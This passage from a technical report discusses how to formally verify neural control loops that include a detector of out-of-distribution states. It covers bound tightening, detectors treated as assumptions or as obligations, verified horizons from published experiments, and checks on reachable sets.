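INVPROP, the method that Kotha and colleagues use to enclose the inputs a detector accepts, can use constraints on later layers to tighten the bounds on any layer before them. For a simple system with two state variables, it enclosed the set of states that lead to an obstacle ten steps later. The enclosure had 1.46 times the true volume, compared with about 4,000 times for the previous method, and INVPROP took less than half as long to compute it.

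The work grows with the square of the depth, though, so doubling the horizon quadruples it. Kotha and colleagues suggest applying the constraint only to the layers closest to the output. For an object detection network with 167,000 neurons, they tightened only the last two intermediate layers, and the verifier proved 54 of 116 difficult cases instead of 48. In a closed loop, the engineer could similarly use acceptance at step $t$ to tighten only the bounds of the few steps before it.

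### Leaving out copies of the detector

When the detector is an assumption, the engineer can drop any of its copies without making the proof unsound. Dropping a copy only adds trajectories, so if none in the larger set is unsafe, none that the full detector accepts is unsafe either. But the solver may then return an unsafe trajectory that a dropped copy would have rejected.

This suggests starting with the 1,000-unit query. If the answer is UNSAT, the conditional guarantee follows, and the model is safe even on trajectories that the detector rejects. If the solver returns a trajectory, the engineer runs the detector on its ten state-action pairs, which takes almost no time. If the detector accepts all ten, the trajectory refutes the conditional guarantee, and adding copies of the detector to the query won't change that. If it rejects the pair at step 4, for example, the engineer adds a copy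 at that step alone, which brings the query to 1,050 units, and runs the solver again. The query never exceeds 1,500 units, though the repeated attempts can take longer in total than one attempt with all ten copies.

The engineer can also loosen the condition by replacing the detector with a simpler shape that contains its acceptance region. A box needs six linear inequalities per step and adds no ReLU units, so the query still has 1,000. The planes that preimage bounding computes can fit the region more closely. With either shape, a counterexample may lie inside the shape but outside the acceptance region, which the engineer can check by running the detector on it.

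When the verifier must prove that the detector accepts the loop's states, a simpler shape used in place of the acceptance region must lie inside that region rather than contain it. Otherwise, the verifier could prove that the loop stays in the shape even though the detector rejects some of the states the loop reaches. Dropping the acceptance check at any step means the verifier no longer has to prove acceptance at that step.

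### Verified horizons without a detector

Experiments on loops with a neural controller and a neural plant model show how long a horizon is feasible without a detector, which would make the query larger. Wu and colleagues trained and verified controllers for five simulated systems, using plant models with two small ReLU layers each. The last two columns of the table give the network sizes multiplied by the horizon, using the 50-unit detector from the illustration.

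| System | State variables | Steps verified | Steps verified, best earlier method | ReLU units in the plant copies | ReLU units a detector would add |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 3 | 80 | 8 | 1,280 | 4,000 |
| Car among moving obstacles | 4 | 50 | 13 | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Planar drone, fixed obstacles | 6 | 50 | 14 | 600 | 2,500 |
| Planar drone, moving obstacles | 6 | 50 | 8 | 600 | 2,500 |
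| Drone in three dimensions | 12 | 15 | 4 | 480 | 750 |

The drones' time step is 0.02 seconds, so 50 steps cover one second of flight and 15 steps cover 0.3 seconds. In all five systems, the detector copies would contain more ReLU units than the plant copies. A detector added to networks this small has to be small too.

The long horizons depend on training the controller to be verifiable. Wu and colleagues extend the horizon one step at a time and penalise the controller whenever the computed bounds touch the unsafe set. They also train separate controllers for starting regions where the first one fails. With a single controller, they could verify only 74.7% of the starting regions for the three-dimensional drone. The same training could include a detector as an obligation by also penalising the controller whenever the upper bound on the detector's score exceeds the threshold. The controller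 would then learn to stay provably within the region covered by the plant model's training data.

Wu and colleagues divide the horizon into stretches to save memory. The verifier computes a box that contains all states at the end of one stretch and starts the next from that box, so it never processes the whole unrolled network at once. For lane following at 20 steps, 20 rounds of training on one starting region took 24.8 seconds with this method and 185.5 seconds without it. Wu and colleagues don't report the total time for verifying a finished controller, so their results provide no baseline for the time a detector would add.

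*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) encloses the reachable states of loops in which the plant model, the controller or both are neural networks, and does so fast enough for planning. The method preserves linear relations between variables from step to step, and training penalises large reachable sets. Shen and Chou tested it on drones and on a robot that pushes a T-shaped object, including on real hardware, and on systems with up to 72 dimensions.

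The planning problem uses a box around the starting state to represent sensor errors, modelling errors and disturbances together. Such a box doesn't limit how wrong the model can become once a trajectory leaves the training data.

### The missing three-network query

A search of arXiv found no published query that combines a detector, a controller and a learned plant model over several steps, but the search was not exhaustive.

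*Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (2024) introduces the nearest match, a benchmark called Cersyve-9. It contains nine control tasks in which a mixed-integer solver checks a neural safety certificate against the system's dynamics and control policy. A safety certificate is a function whose value distinguishes between states from which the system can remain safe and states from which it may not. In the robot dog task, a single neural network models the plant and controller together.

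The certificate, like a detector, maps a state to a number that the solver compares with a threshold, so a similar encoding could probably work for a detector. But the certificate is about safety, and a state can count as safe even if the plant model has no data for that state.

Without a published example, counts such as the one above are the only guide to the cost of the complete query.

### Checking the detector on a reachable set

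An engineer who uses the detector as an obligation can avoid the large query. The verifier first computes, without the detector, a set $R_t$ that contains every state the modelled loop can reach at step $t$. The tools that Wu and colleagues and Li and colleagues describe produce such sets anyway, usually as boxes, to compare them with the unsafe set. For each step, a second query then asks whether

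$$x\in R_t,\qquad s(x,\pi(x))>\tau$$

has a solution. In the illustration, this query contains one controller and one autoencoder, or 90 ReLU units, at every step. Searching through the unrolled loop takes up to 990. Including the controller matters, because otherwise the solver could combine a state with an action that the controller never takes there.

If a forward invariant set $R$ contains the starting states, one check on $R$ covers an unlimited horizon. For a finite horizon, the engineer could check one large box that encloses all ten sets, but the box may include states that no step reaches. Ten separate checks are usually better because the queries are so small.

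The disadvantage is that $R_t$ can contain unreachable states. Suppose that at some step the two state variables are always equal and range from −1 to 1. A detector that accepts any state whose variables differ by at most 0.5 then accepts every reachable state at that step. The smallest box around these states also contains $(1,-1)$, which the detector rejects, so the check fails. If the verifier splits the starting set so that the states fall into four equal segments, each segment fits in a box of width 0.5 and all four checks succeed. The unrolled query doesn't need this splitting because it keeps the exact relation between the starting state and every later one.

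Reachable sets are also easier to reuse, because they remain valid when the engineer retrains the detector or changes the threshold, and only the small queries need repeating. An upper bound on the score over all the sets shows every threshold at which the obligation holds.

The verifier can use the same sets when it treats the detector as an assumption. After each step, it replaces $R_t$ with a smaller box that still contains every state in $R_t$ that the detector accepts, and continues from that box. In the loop $x'=1.5x$ with starts in $[0.7,1]$, the states at step 1 fill $[1.05,1.5]$, of which the detector accepts $[1.05,1.1]$. The next step maps this interval to $[1.575,1.65]$, which is safe.

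With starts in $[0.8,1]$, the detector accepts no state at step 1, so the verifier can already report that the guarantee is empty. A nonempty box does not prove that the guarantee covers any trajectory, because the loop may never reach the accepted states in the box. The engineer still has to search for an accepted trajectory of full length.
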